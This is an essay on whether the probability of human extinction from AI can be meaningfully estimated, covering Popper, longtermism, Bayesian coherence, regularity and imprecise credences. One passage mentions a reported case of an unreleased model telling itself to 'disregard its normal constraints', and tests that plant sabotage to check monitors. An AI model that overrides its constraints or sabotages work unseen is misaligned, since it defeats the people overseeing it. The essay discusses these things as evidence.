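People can often foresee the effects of knowledge they do not have. An amateur chess player cannot predict every move a grandmaster will make, since anyone who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but the amateur can be almost certain of losing. A drug company has to test its new compounds because it does not know which will work, but it can still assume in its planning that roughly one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials will eventually be approved.

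Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning, gives an example in *against longtermism* (2020) that seems to favour Deutsch. Nobody in the year 1200 could have given a low probability to the invention of the internet in the 1990s, because nobody could have thought of it. But people in 1200 could have considered the possibility that every human being might die, so a forecaster can consider extinction without knowing what would cause it.

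If somebody in 1200 had estimated the probability of human extinction by 2000, the estimate would have been worth very little, because it could not have accounted for nuclear weapons or vaccines. This is a reason to distrust the estimate, which is a weaker conclusion than Deutsch's.

Philosophers have also disputed Popper's second step. *On an argument for the impossibility of prediction in the social sciences* argues that people and scientific communities could in principle predict their own original acts. It accepts that the impossibility argument works under a special definition of an original act, but denies that social developments depend on such acts.

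The examples of the chess player and the drug company refute the claim that future knowledge can never be given a probability, but they don't establish the probability of extinction from AI. Both can base their forecasts on thousands of past games or trials, whereas there is no past case of people living alongside a superintelligence.

### Infinitely many possible futures

Masrani's main target was *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They assumed an expected quadrillion (10¹⁵) future people, and supposed that a billion dollars in grants could lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001%. A $10,000 donation pays for one hundred-thousandth of that reduction, which saves 10¹⁵ × 0.00001 × 0.00001, or 100,000, lives in expectation. The same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about three.

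Masrani objects that the expected number of future people is undefined. There are infinitely many possible futures, he says, because for every whole number there is a possible future in which somebody shouts it. He asks us to picture an endless row of balls, alternately white and black, with black for the futures in which some catastrophe has destroyed us. Half of the balls seem to be black, but if we rearrange the same balls so that there are two black ones for every white one, two thirds seem to be black. Nothing about the balls makes either order the right one. Masrani concludes that the probability of a black ball is meaningless, as is any probability or expected value taken over all possible futures.

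The example shows that we can't find a probability by counting when there are infinitely many possibilities, but there are other ways to find one. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. This could take any number of tosses, so there are infinitely many outcomes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. Suppose also that each outcome is represented by a ball, which is black if the number of tosses is even and white if it is odd. The probability of black is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. Rearranging the balls makes no difference, because positive numbers with a finite sum have the same sum in any order.

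In the discussion below Masrani's *A case against strong longtermism*, Max Daniel pointed out that a radioactive atom could decay at any of infinitely many moments, yet physicists can calculate the chance that it will decay in the next ten minutes. A forecaster of extinction also does not have to list every possible future, because in each one humanity either is or is not extinct by 2036.

Several critics said that Masrani's argument would also rule out giving probabilities to dice rolls and party guests. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani answered that people may assume whatever probabilities are useful to them, as long as they can defend the assumptions with data or a physical theory. He no longer relies on infinity here, and objects instead that there are no data about the long-run future and, because of Popper's argument, there can be no theory of it either. The mathematics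 therefore adds nothing to Popper's case against giving extinction a probability.

Masrani's reply contains a better example of an undefined expected value, which philosophers call the Pasadena game. Somebody again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* dollars when *n* is odd and loses that amount when *n* is even. Multiplying each payment by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives the series

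1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms sum to ln 2, or about 0.69. Taking one gain and then two losses each time (1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …) gives half that. Other orders can give any total, so the game has no expected value. The philosopher Mark Colyvan, whom Masrani quotes, points out that if there is even a tiny chance that ordering a pizza will lead to playing the game, ordering a pizza has no expected value either.

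The Pasadena game has no expected value, because its possible gains and losses grow without limit, but each of its outcomes still has a probability. The missing expected value is a serious problem for longtermists who add up the value of all possible futures, since they have no guarantee that the sum exists. It does not affect a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, or an estimate of how many people now alive a policy would save in expectation, because neither involves unlimited numbers.

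### Trial data and credences

Masrani's friend Ben Chugg makes a more practical complaint in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020). He objects to comparing a figure for malaria nets, which comes from collected data, with one for AI safety that somebody has merely thought up. He might believe that work on AI safety will reduce existential risk by 5%, while somebody else says 10⁻¹⁹%, and he sees no way to decide between them. He doesn't think asking experts would help, since they have no data either.

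Chugg accepts the reply that every such estimate is uncertain and that the difference is one of degree, but says that greater uncertainty makes an estimate more arbitrary and should make us more sceptical. But he also writes that forecasts of an AI takeover are "of an entirely different nature" from the results of randomised trials. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and it is more plausible that the difference is one of degree. A trial of malaria nets in one set of villages cannot measure what nets bought next year will do in another country. A donor has to judge how well the result carries over, which is harder the less the new case resembles the old one.

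In the forum discussion, Masrani proposed that people compare subjective probabilities only with other subjective probabilities, never with ones derived from data. This rule would stop people from presenting a guess as if it were a measurement. But a foundation that has to divide its money between malaria nets and AI safety cannot follow it, because any division implies some view of how much good each will do.

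Chugg has a stronger argument when he says that longtermists can change their assumptions to get the answer they want. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending on AI safety does more good than spending on malaria nets if a billion dollars lowers the risk by more than about one part in 3.5 billion. No study could show that the true effect is smaller than that, and even if one did, a longtermist could get the same answer by assuming more future people. Chugg cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be 10⁶⁴ of them, in which case lowering the risk by even 10⁻¹⁹% would save 10⁴³ lives in expectation. Masrani adds that somebody could invent "super x-risks" with still higher stakes and use the same reasoning to take money away from work on existential risks.

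This criticism doesn't apply to Hubinger's estimate, which may be wrong but has a deadline and isn't multiplied by an adjustable number of future people.

### Ten years and a billion years

Masrani criticizes people who use expected values "to peer one billion years into the future". Over that time, almost everything about human life could depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Forecasts for the next ten years depend less on new discoveries, since most of the people, laws and factories that will matter in 2036 already exist.

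However, limiting a forecast to the near future helps less with AI than with most subjects, because knowledge in the field grows quickly and both the danger and any protection against it would depend largely on knowledge that nobody has yet. Next year, somebody may find a cheap way to build a superintelligence or a reliable way to control one. A forecast of an asteroid's position in a hundred years could easily be more trustworthy than a forecast of what AI will do in ten.

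Anyone confident that AI will *not* kill everyone by 2036 is also relying on a view about future discoveries. They must believe either that nobody will learn to build a dangerous enough system or that people will learn to control it in time. Zender recalls the physicist Albert Michelson declaring in 1894 that the more important fundamental laws of physics had all been discovered. Relativity and quantum mechanics soon followed. Michelson was making a bold prediction about knowledge, though expecting little to change can sound cautious.

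If Popper's argument shows that nobody can forecast extinction, it counts equally against people who are sure of disaster, such as Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, and those who dismiss them. In a report carried by Scripps News, CNN asked Larsen whether he had any doubt that the current path leads to superintelligence. He answered that it would happen "unless we take deliberate steps to stop it".

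Chugg still thinks people should keep reducing the threat of nuclear war and pandemics, because those problems already exist and we can see that they matter without guessing how many people will live in the future. This is sensible, but it also depends on a view of what is likely. Although nuclear weapons already exist, there would be little reason to spend money on preventing a nuclear war if we were sure that it would never happen.

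### Claims that nobody can refute

Khlaaf's demand that scientific claims be falsifiable also goes back to Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Popper knew that no observation strictly refutes a probability between zero and one, since a fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row. He said scientists should reject a probability if it makes the observed results extremely unlikely. That test requires a record of repeated outcomes, which cannot exist for human extinction. Khlaaf's demand also creates a problem for people who dismiss the danger, since only extinction could refute the claim that AI will never kill everyone.

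People can test parts of a prediction of extinction much sooner than the whole. CNN's report notes that when Elon Musk says SpaceX will put people on Mars within five to seven years, one can ask whether the company has a suitable spacecraft or a lander, and it has neither. One can ask similar questions about AI. For AI to kill everyone in the way Soares fears, somebody would have to build systems far better than people at research and planning. Those systems would have to pursue aims their makers did not intend, people would have to fail to stop them, and the systems would need some physical means of killing everybody.

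Researchers can look for evidence on each of these premises. They can measure how well AI systems do research and whether the systems improve their successors without human help. They can also check whether models follow instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced new cases in which its models had not behaved as intended, including one in which an unreleased model had told itself to "disregard its normal constraints". Researchers can also plant sabotage in a model's work and see whether the people and programs monitoring the model detect it.

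Specialists in other fields can examine the physical means. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that assembling a virus requires the right sequence, temperature and order, and that the process fails if any piece is out of place. He added that instructions for chemical weapons are openly available, but laws and controls on supplies keep the weapons rare. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to be carried in on a USB drive, which shows that such systems are hard to reach but can be reached.

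Soares thinks such details are irrelevant, because an AI that kept improving itself would invent methods that people cannot imagine. He shares Popper's premise that nobody can know a discovery in advance, but concludes from it that our failure to think of a way for AI to kill everyone is not much reassurance. He reasons like the amateur who expects to lose to a grandmaster without knowing how. Xing calls this sort of argument "handwaving" and says that laws need a chain of physical evidence.

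But the amateur knows from past games that the opponent is a grandmaster. Soares needs comparable evidence that somebody can build an AI that much more capable than people, a premise that researchers can investigate. If AI systems stopped improving well short of that level, his argument would be much weaker long before any forecast's deadline. If they keep improving, the evidence will be harder to interpret, because tests on a system that people can still control may not show how a much more capable one would behave.

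## The view that a probability is a degree of belief and can always be given

Bayesians think that a probability only has to express a degree of belief, so anyone with an opinion about extinction can give one, even without a reference class of similar events. Deutsch and Masrani think that a probability has to come from data or a good explanation.

### Bets and coherence

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, set out this view in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it independently soon afterwards. Both measured beliefs by the choices they lead to. Ramsey wrote that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run, and that we would stay at home if we didn't believe this strongly enough. A belief can be given a number using the price a person would accept for a ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true.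 If they would buy or sell the ticket at 80 cents, their degree of belief in the statement is 80%.

A person whose credences violate the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, which philosophers call a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with a credence of 51% in a statement and 51% in its denial. This person will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and another 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so they lose two cents whatever happens.

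A bookmaker can also make a Dutch book against someone who thinks a narrow event more likely than a wider one that includes it. Suppose someone gives 30% to an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more in Japan next year, but only 20% to one of magnitude 6 or more. The bookmaker sells them a ticket that pays a dollar in the first case for 30 cents, and buys from them a ticket that pays a dollar in the second for 20 cents, which leaves them 10 cents down. If an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more strikes, they collect a dollar and owe a dollar, so they still lose 10 cents. They lose the same amount if no earthquake reaches magnitude 6. If the largest earthquake is a 6.5, they owe a dollar and collect nothing, so they lose $1.10. A forecaster who gave extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which includes extinction, would be making the same mistake.

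Credences that obey the rules of probability are coherent, and no set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss.

### Betting on the end of the world

A ticket that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless, because its owner would be dead when the payment came due. Hubinger should pay nothing for it, and so should somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, so the price can't be used to measure what either of them believes.

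People can bet on extinction if the person who expects it is paid in advance. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Such a bet is a loan that the borrower would not have to repay if the world ended. Leaving interest aside, someone who gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance should be willing to borrow $100 now and promise to repay $111 in ten years. For someone who gives it a 0.1% chance, the fair repayment is $100.10. The difference is about one percentage point of interest a year, which would be hard to detect because people also differ in how much they need the money and how far they trust the borrower.

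Ramsey's train passenger suggests a better reply, which is that people act on their beliefs about extinction before anyone dies. A person who expects extinction within ten years has less reason to save for a pension, and a government that passes or rejects a licensing law is acting on some view of the danger. Such choices reveal degrees of belief only roughly, since someone may keep paying into a pension out of habit or in case they are wrong. But they show that a belief about extinction can guide action even if nobody can collect on a bet about it.

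De Finetti later gave a version of the argument that uses scores instead of money. Under the Brier rule, where lower scores are better, credences of 51% and 51% in a statement and its denial score 0.49² + 0.51², or 0.5002, whichever is true. Credences of 50% and 50% score 0.5. The coherent pair is closer to the truth even if nobody survives to work out the score, so this version applies to extinction, unlike the betting version.

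### Starting from zero

A person can coherently give extinction a probability of zero, as long as they give survival 100%. Few Bayesians would advise this, because Bayes' rule updates odds by multiplying them, and odds of zero stay at zero however many times they are multiplied. Suppose instead that a person gives a hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999, and then finds evidence that is 50 times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The odds become 50 to 999, so the probability rises to 50/1,049, or about 4.8%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 71%.

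*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that humans have never gone extinct, so the base rate is zero and any estimate "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this would also keep the estimate at zero whatever AI systems did. The essay calls the record only a mild comfort, since the past is a limited guide to the future. The record is a good reason to start low, but not at zero, just as nobody would conclude from five tails in a row that a coin has no chance of landing heads.

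Many Bayesians therefore add a principle called regularity, which requires a positive probability for everything that is possible. The statistician Dennis Lindley called a similar principle Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken.

### A dart with infinitely many places to land

The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, lists ten reasons for wanting regularity to be true and then argues that it is false. He imagines a dart thrown at random at the line from 0 to 1. It could land on any point, and no point is more likely than another. If each point had a probability of one in a million, two million of them would together have a probability of 2, which is impossible. Any other positive number leads to the same problem, so every point must have a probability of zero, even though the dart will land on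 one of them.

The philosopher David Lewis hoped to save regularity with infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every ordinary fraction. Hájek replies by adding points to the line that are only infinitesimally far apart, so that the probability of hitting any one of them is again zero. He compares the dispute to an arms race. The philosopher Alexander Pruss proved that regularity always fails if there are more possible outcomes than available probabilities, so its opponents can defeat it by adding outcomes.

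These cases are also a problem for Bayes' rule and expected value. If you learn that the dart landed on exactly ½, you should become certain of it, but the usual formula gives zero divided by zero. And a free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart lands on exactly ½ has an expected value of zero, the same as no ticket, although having it is plainly better. Hájek also argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

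None of this is a reason to give extinction a probability of zero. Each point where the dart could land has zero probability because there are infinitely many equally likely points, but the question of whether humanity will be extinct by 2036 has only two answers. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, says that the infinite cases philosophers discuss most do not come up in scientific practice, and that the infinite cases that do come up need only "enough" regularity. The dart example also does little to show that someone who gives extinction a probability of zero could later raise it. A person can go from zero to certainty about where the dart landed only because the evidence also had a probability of zero beforehand. Evidence about AI, such as a safety test result, normally has a positive probability beforehand, and such evidence cannot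 raise a probability from zero.

Another of Hájek's arguments bears more directly on whether a probability can always be given. Some philosophers hold that people making a choice must regard it as free, and so cannot give a probability to what they will choose, although onlookers can. Hájek calls such cases controversial but thinks it is at least permissible to have no credence about one's own choice. If so, the head of an AI company deciding whether to train a dangerous system may have no overall probability of extinction, because that probability depends on the decision. But to decide, this person needs only the probability of extinction under each option, and the argument does not rule out either of those.

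### Cowen's agnosticism and Alexander's starship

Few people who dismiss the danger say that its probability is exactly zero. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, instead recommended "radical agnosticism" in his blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023). He argues that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. In his view, extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other future that anyone can describe. He also suspects that arguing about AI makes people gloomier, because it is much easier to describe how everything ends than how a new society would hold together. He concludes that we should "take the plunge".

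Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to argue that since we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, we would have no idea what it was going to do, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

Alexander could not find a better argument in Cowen's post. Cowen might mean that new technologies have a good record, because perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture began have not killed us. But one could also count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species appeared and its predecessor died out. The first count suggests a risk of about 0% and the second about 100%, so a sceptic has to explain why the first is the right one.

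Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of very many possibilities. If that made extinction unlikely, the starship would become less likely to be dangerous whenever someone thought of another thing its crew might want, such as uranium or converts to their religion. But the possibilities are not equally likely, and extinction could occur in more than one of them. If there were a hundred equally likely futures and everyone died in thirty of them, extinction would have a probability of 30%, even though each future had a probability of only 1%.

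Alexander also rejects the rule that a risk should be treated as zero until someone proves it exists. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people, though nobody had yet studied the question.

He is somewhat unfair to Cowen, who gives reasons for going ahead that don't rest on uncertainty. Cowen thinks that the stability Americans are used to is ending anyway, that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that if America waited, China might take the lead. He also supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it. But his reasons for going ahead depend on forecasts. He expects the good effects of AI to outweigh the bad considerably, which is a prediction about effects that he says nobody can predict. And even if stability is ending, some ways forward may be much more dangerous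 than others.

For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* adds that Cowen also called recent progress in AI unpredictable, even though some people had predicted it. This is a fair point against the claim that nobody can foresee anything about AI, but it is easier to predict what AI will be able to do next than whether it will kill everyone.

### How much a single number can tell us

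Alexander returned to the subject in 2024, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Like Hickman, he thinks numbers are clearer than words such as "unlikely". He also answers the complaint that giving a number implies more knowledge than anyone has. The chance of heads is 50% for a fair coin, and also for a coin that you know is biased without knowing which way. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much we know about them, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a number can ask.

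The difference in evidence affects how much each probability should change when something new happens. If the fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still 50%. If you started out thinking every degree of bias in the other coin was equally likely, ten heads in a row should raise your probability of another to 11/12, or about 92%. Alexander accepts that people hold probabilities about AI less firmly than those about elections or the weather, and a Bayesian can take this to mean that people expect their probabilities about AI to change a lot. Some philosophers prefer a range of probabilities to a single number.

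Alexander says, more strangely, that somebody who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Chugg and Masrani answered the essay on their podcast, in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, and called this use of 50% insane. The 50% rule does lead to odd results. If ignorance means 50% for extinction by 2050 and also 50% for extinction by 2100, the chance of extinction between those dates must be zero, and nobody could know that from ignorance. Alexander's argument hardly depends on the claim, however, because he immediately says that we know quite a lot. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, for instance, so the probability should start low, though higher for AI than for a new way of cracking walnuts. His own figure was 20% for AI destroying all humans before 2100. A year earlier, he had given 33% for extinction with no deadline.

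Coherence does not favour his figure over any other. A person who gives extinction 0.001% and survival 99.999% is as coherent as one who gives each 50%, and neither is open to a Dutch book. Bayesians often reply that evidence will bring the two estimates together. A piece of evidence 50 times more likely if extinction is coming than if it is not would move the first person to about 0.05% and the second to 98%. After four independent pieces of that strength, both would be above 98%. But this works only if they agree on how strong each piece is, and people who disagree about AI tend to disagree about that too. If a model misbehaves in a test, one person may see a warning of extinction and another a fault that engineers will fix.

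Alexander's best evidence that some numbers are better than others comes from Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters. If the team gives a 17% chance that an American president will be impeached, 17% is a better number than 38% because the team is well calibrated, other good forecasters come to similar numbers, and an oil trader who relied on the team's figures would do better than one who guessed. Alexander thinks it would be pointless to deny that such a number is the chance of the event.

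This is convincing for impeachments, but nobody can check his 20% in the same way. He argues that a scientist's probability still tells us something because it points to arguments that persuaded someone who knows the subject, just as climatologists' belief in global warming does. That is true, but climatologists' arguments have persuaded almost all of their colleagues, while AI researchers' estimates of the probability of extinction range from under 1% to 100%. So Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that Hubinger's 10% is a meaningful statement of belief, as Bayesians can show, and still ask why a government should trust it.

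### How small is too small?

Anyone who accepts regularity must also give a positive probability to an alien invasion next year. Advisor Perspectives' *Guide AI Safety Debate After Sam Altman's Ouster* (2023), a column that is optimistic about AI, describes how people worried about AI ask for your probability of extinction and, since zero is obviously wrong, then ask whether you shouldn't be very cautious. But accepting that the probability is above zero doesn't commit anyone to being very cautious. If the chance of an alien invasion is one in a trillion, we can admit that it is possible and do nothing about it. The disagreement is about how large the probability of extinction is, and how large it has to be before people should act.

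In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a rough guide. The comparison is loose, because planes take off all the time and AI development has no obvious equivalent of a flight. But under his principle the burden of proof falls on people who want to ignore the danger, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. The two rules can be combined if a small probability is enough to justify research but not a ban.

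Price's principle can be abused. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use secret powers to save a thousand lives. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10¹⁵, so you keep your money. He then raises his promise to 10²⁰ lives. If your credence stays the same, the $10 now saves 100,000 lives in expectation, far more than any charity could save with it. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Regularity leaves you vulnerable to the mugging because it forbids a credence of zero, the only credence that a large enough promise cannot outweigh.

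One way out is to believe the stranger less as his promises grow. If the credence falls at least as fast as the number of lives rises, he gains nothing by promising more. Another way is to limit how much any outcome can be worth. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show that such a limit also matters for AI. They model a planner who weighs the wealth that AI could bring against the risk of extinction. With realistic aversion to risk, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. Without a limit on how good life can become, the chance of immense wealth can outweigh the risk of extinction, so a vast stake can also be an argument for taking the risk.

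Price thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities researchers give are far from tiny. He is right about estimates such as Hubinger's. A 10% chance of extinction means an expected 830 million deaths, not counting people not yet born. Even the 0.015% or so that Narayanan and Kapoor would call optimistic means more than a million. Narayanan and Kapoor may have good reasons to doubt these numbers, but Pascal's mugging isn't one of them, because the numbers are too large.

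The mugging becomes relevant again when we ask what a particular donation would achieve. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, donating $10,000 lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by one part in ten billion. If that catastrophe is extinction and we count only people now alive, the donation saves 0.83 lives in expectation, against about three if it goes to malaria nets. The AI safety donation saves more lives only if we include the quadrillion future people, which makes it look much more like the stranger's promise. A small share in a large effort is not always a mugging, since a vote can be worth casting even though it hardly ever decides an election. But pooling many donations would not remove the dependence on future people, because each dollar would still lower the risk by as little. If a billion dollars lowered the risk a hundred times as much as Greaves and MacAskill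 suppose, the same $10,000 would save 83 people now alive in expectation, more than malaria nets would save, even without counting future people.

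## The view that ranges should replace single numbers

A Bayesian who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 10% can rarely say why it should not be 9% or 11%. Some philosophers therefore think that a belief based on so little evidence should be a range, such as 0.1% to 10%, which they call an imprecise credence. They agree with Bayesians that people can have degrees of belief about extinction, but deny that a rational person must settle on one number.

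Whether using a range makes a difference depends on what the number is for. Suppose a government can buy a precaution that costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that it counts extinction as a loss of 1,000 units. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the precaution saves 0.1 × *p* × 1,000 units in expectation, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above the break-even probability of 1%. An official who puts *p* at 10% should buy the precaution, and one who puts it at 0.5% should not. A range of 0.1% to 10% includes the break-even probability, so the range alone does not settle whether to buy the precaution.

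### A committee of probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise credence to a committee. Each member has a complete, coherent set of probabilities, and the members together represent one person's beliefs. The lower bound for extinction is the lowest probability that any member gives it, and the upper bound is the highest. Every member applies Bayes' rule to new evidence. If the range starts at 0.1% to 10%, evidence that is 50 times more likely if extinction is coming than if it is not would move it to about 4.8% to 85%. Equally strong evidence against extinction would instead move the original range to about 0.002% to 0.2%.

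The two bounds leave out part of what the committee believes. Suppose every member thinks the precaution would cut the risk by a tenth. The range is then 0.1% to 10% without it and 0.09% to 9% with it. These ranges overlap almost completely, even though every member thinks the precaution makes extinction less likely.

Single numbers for two events can leave a range for the probability that both happen. If someone gives a 60% probability that a superintelligence will arrive by 2050 and a 60% probability that people won't know how to control one by then, the probability of both can be anything from 20% to 60%, depending on how the two are related. Choosing 36% would assume that they are independent, which this person may have no evidence for.

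Ranges also change the betting argument for coherence, which assumed that a person would buy or sell a ticket at the same price. Someone whose range for an earthquake is 20% to 40% might buy a ticket that pays one dollar if it happens for up to 20 cents, sell one for at least 40 cents, and refuse to trade at prices in between. A bookmaker cannot exploit that refusal. The philosopher Seamus Bradley criticises betting arguments of this kind and prefers sets of probabilities for decisions such as how to design flood defences without knowing how often floods will come.

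### Whether the lower bound can be zero

A committee member who gives extinction a probability of zero will stay at zero whatever the evidence, so the lower bound never rises. The evidence that moved 10% to 85% would turn a range of 0% to 10% into 0% to 85%. Regularity would exclude this member but still allow a member at every positive probability, however small. After any finite amount of evidence, some member who started low enough would still be below one in a billion.

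Evidence cannot narrow a range from 0 to 1. Suppose a committee has a member for every probability between 0 and 1, and the same evidence multiplies each member's odds by 50. A member who started at about 0.02% is now at 1%, and one who started at about 15% is now at 90%. For every probability *q* between 0 and 1, the member who started at *q*/(50 − 49*q*) is now at *q*. Every member's probability has risen, but the committee still covers every probability between 0 and 1.

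Philosophers call this problem inertia. It is awkward for people who adopted ranges to respect the evidence. Vallinder explains in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* that, on their view, the set of credence functions behind a range should include every one compatible with the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the resulting dilemma: a range built this way can fail to narrow as new evidence comes in, and the ways of avoiding this seem to rely on something other than evidence. Nothing we know about AI rules out a probability of 0.09% while allowing 0.1%, so starting a range at 0.1% is partly a choice.

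New evidence can also make a range wider. Suppose a friend who knows whether a rumour is true, and has seen how a fair coin landed, tells you only that the coin landed heads if the rumour is true and tails if it is false. If your range for the rumour was 10% to 90%, your probability of heads widens from exactly 50% to that same range. The same would happen if the friend had said heads if the rumour is false and tails if it is true. Critics count this against using ranges, but Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that people can become less opinionated as they gather evidence under a much wider class of theories.

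### How much confidence to place in a number

Intelligence analysts already report confidence separately from probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, studied how national security officials use this distinction. In one of their examples, from 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme. But analysts had found no other parts of such a programme, so Hayden could offer this judgement only with low confidence. Bush said that the low confidence made a pre-emptive attack hard to justify, and decided not to strike.

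Friedman and Zeckhauser think "confidence" covers three things: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. A doctor may say that a patient is unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it, or because a long series of tests found no sign of it. The probability may be the same, but the second judgement depends much less on what the doctor assumed beforehand. Better evidence does not always narrow the range of opinion, since two equally reliable witnesses may contradict each other.

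In experiments, all three separately influenced how officials judged high-stakes decisions, and untrained members of the public could tell them apart when making political forecasts. This shows that people can use the distinctions, but not that officials should act differently on two equal probabilities because one rests on better evidence. In standard decision theory only the probability matters, although Friedman and Zeckhauser add that many people think governments should not harm anyone without solid evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of objection to restricting AI on the basis of a guess.

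Standard theory does give a reason to value new information. Suppose officials think that 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right estimate, which gives an overall probability of 5.05%. Buying the precaution now gains 5.05 − 1, or 4.05 units in expectation. If they could first learn from a study which estimate is right, they would buy the precaution only if it was 10%, for an expected gain of half of 9, or 4.5 units. The study is therefore worth up to 0.45 units if waiting is free. If no study could change their decision, they have no reason to wait.

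Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act on AI too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In a note to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI extinction forecasts do badly on the reliability of evidence and the range of opinion. They don't mention new information there, but elsewhere in the essay they point out that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the organisers paid people to persuade others. This suggests that argument may not narrow the range much, though test results from new AI systems might.

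### Choosing with a range

Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing when the probability is a range. Under the worst-case rule, people compare the options using whichever probability in the range is worst for each. In the government's case, that is 10% whether or not it buys the precaution. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 100 units. The precaution lowers the 10% risk to 9%, so the expected loss is 90 units plus the cost of 1, or 91, and under this rule the government should buy it.

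A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the range. It permits buying the precaution, which is best at 10%. It also permits not buying, which is best at 0.1% because the expected loss is then 1 unit without the precaution and 1.9 with it.

A third approach gives some weight to the worst case and the rest to the best. With weight *w* on the worst case, buying costs 91*w* + 1.9(1 − *w*) and not buying costs 100*w* + (1 − *w*). Buying is cheaper when *w* is above 1/11, or about 9%, so an official above that threshold should buy this precaution even if most of the weight is on the best case.

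The choice of rule matters more if the precaution is expensive. The government should pay up to 10 units under the worst-case rule and up to 5.05 with equal weights, while the permissive rule requires it to buy only if the price is below 0.1. The lower bound has little effect on the first two rules. If the range started at zero, the worst-case rule would give the same answer, and the weight needed to justify the 1-unit precaution would rise only from 9% to 10%.

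The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the best-known case in which people seem to use something like the worst-case rule. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities justifies both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. The worst-case rule justifies both, because red has a probability of 1/3 while blue's could be as low as 0, and "not red" has a probability of 2/3 while that of "not blue" could be as low as 1/3. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may choose this way because in ordinary life they suspect that anyone offering a bet has rigged it.

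### Policies that work across the range

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, which starts with a list of policies and leaves the probabilities until later. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails badly, and revise it to handle them. They often compare policies by regret, the difference between how a policy turns out and how the best available policy would have turned out. In the government's case, the maximum regret from buying the precaution is 0.9 units, which occurs if the probability is 0.1%. The maximum regret from not buying it is 9 units, which occurs if the probability is 10%. Minimising the maximum regret therefore favours buying.

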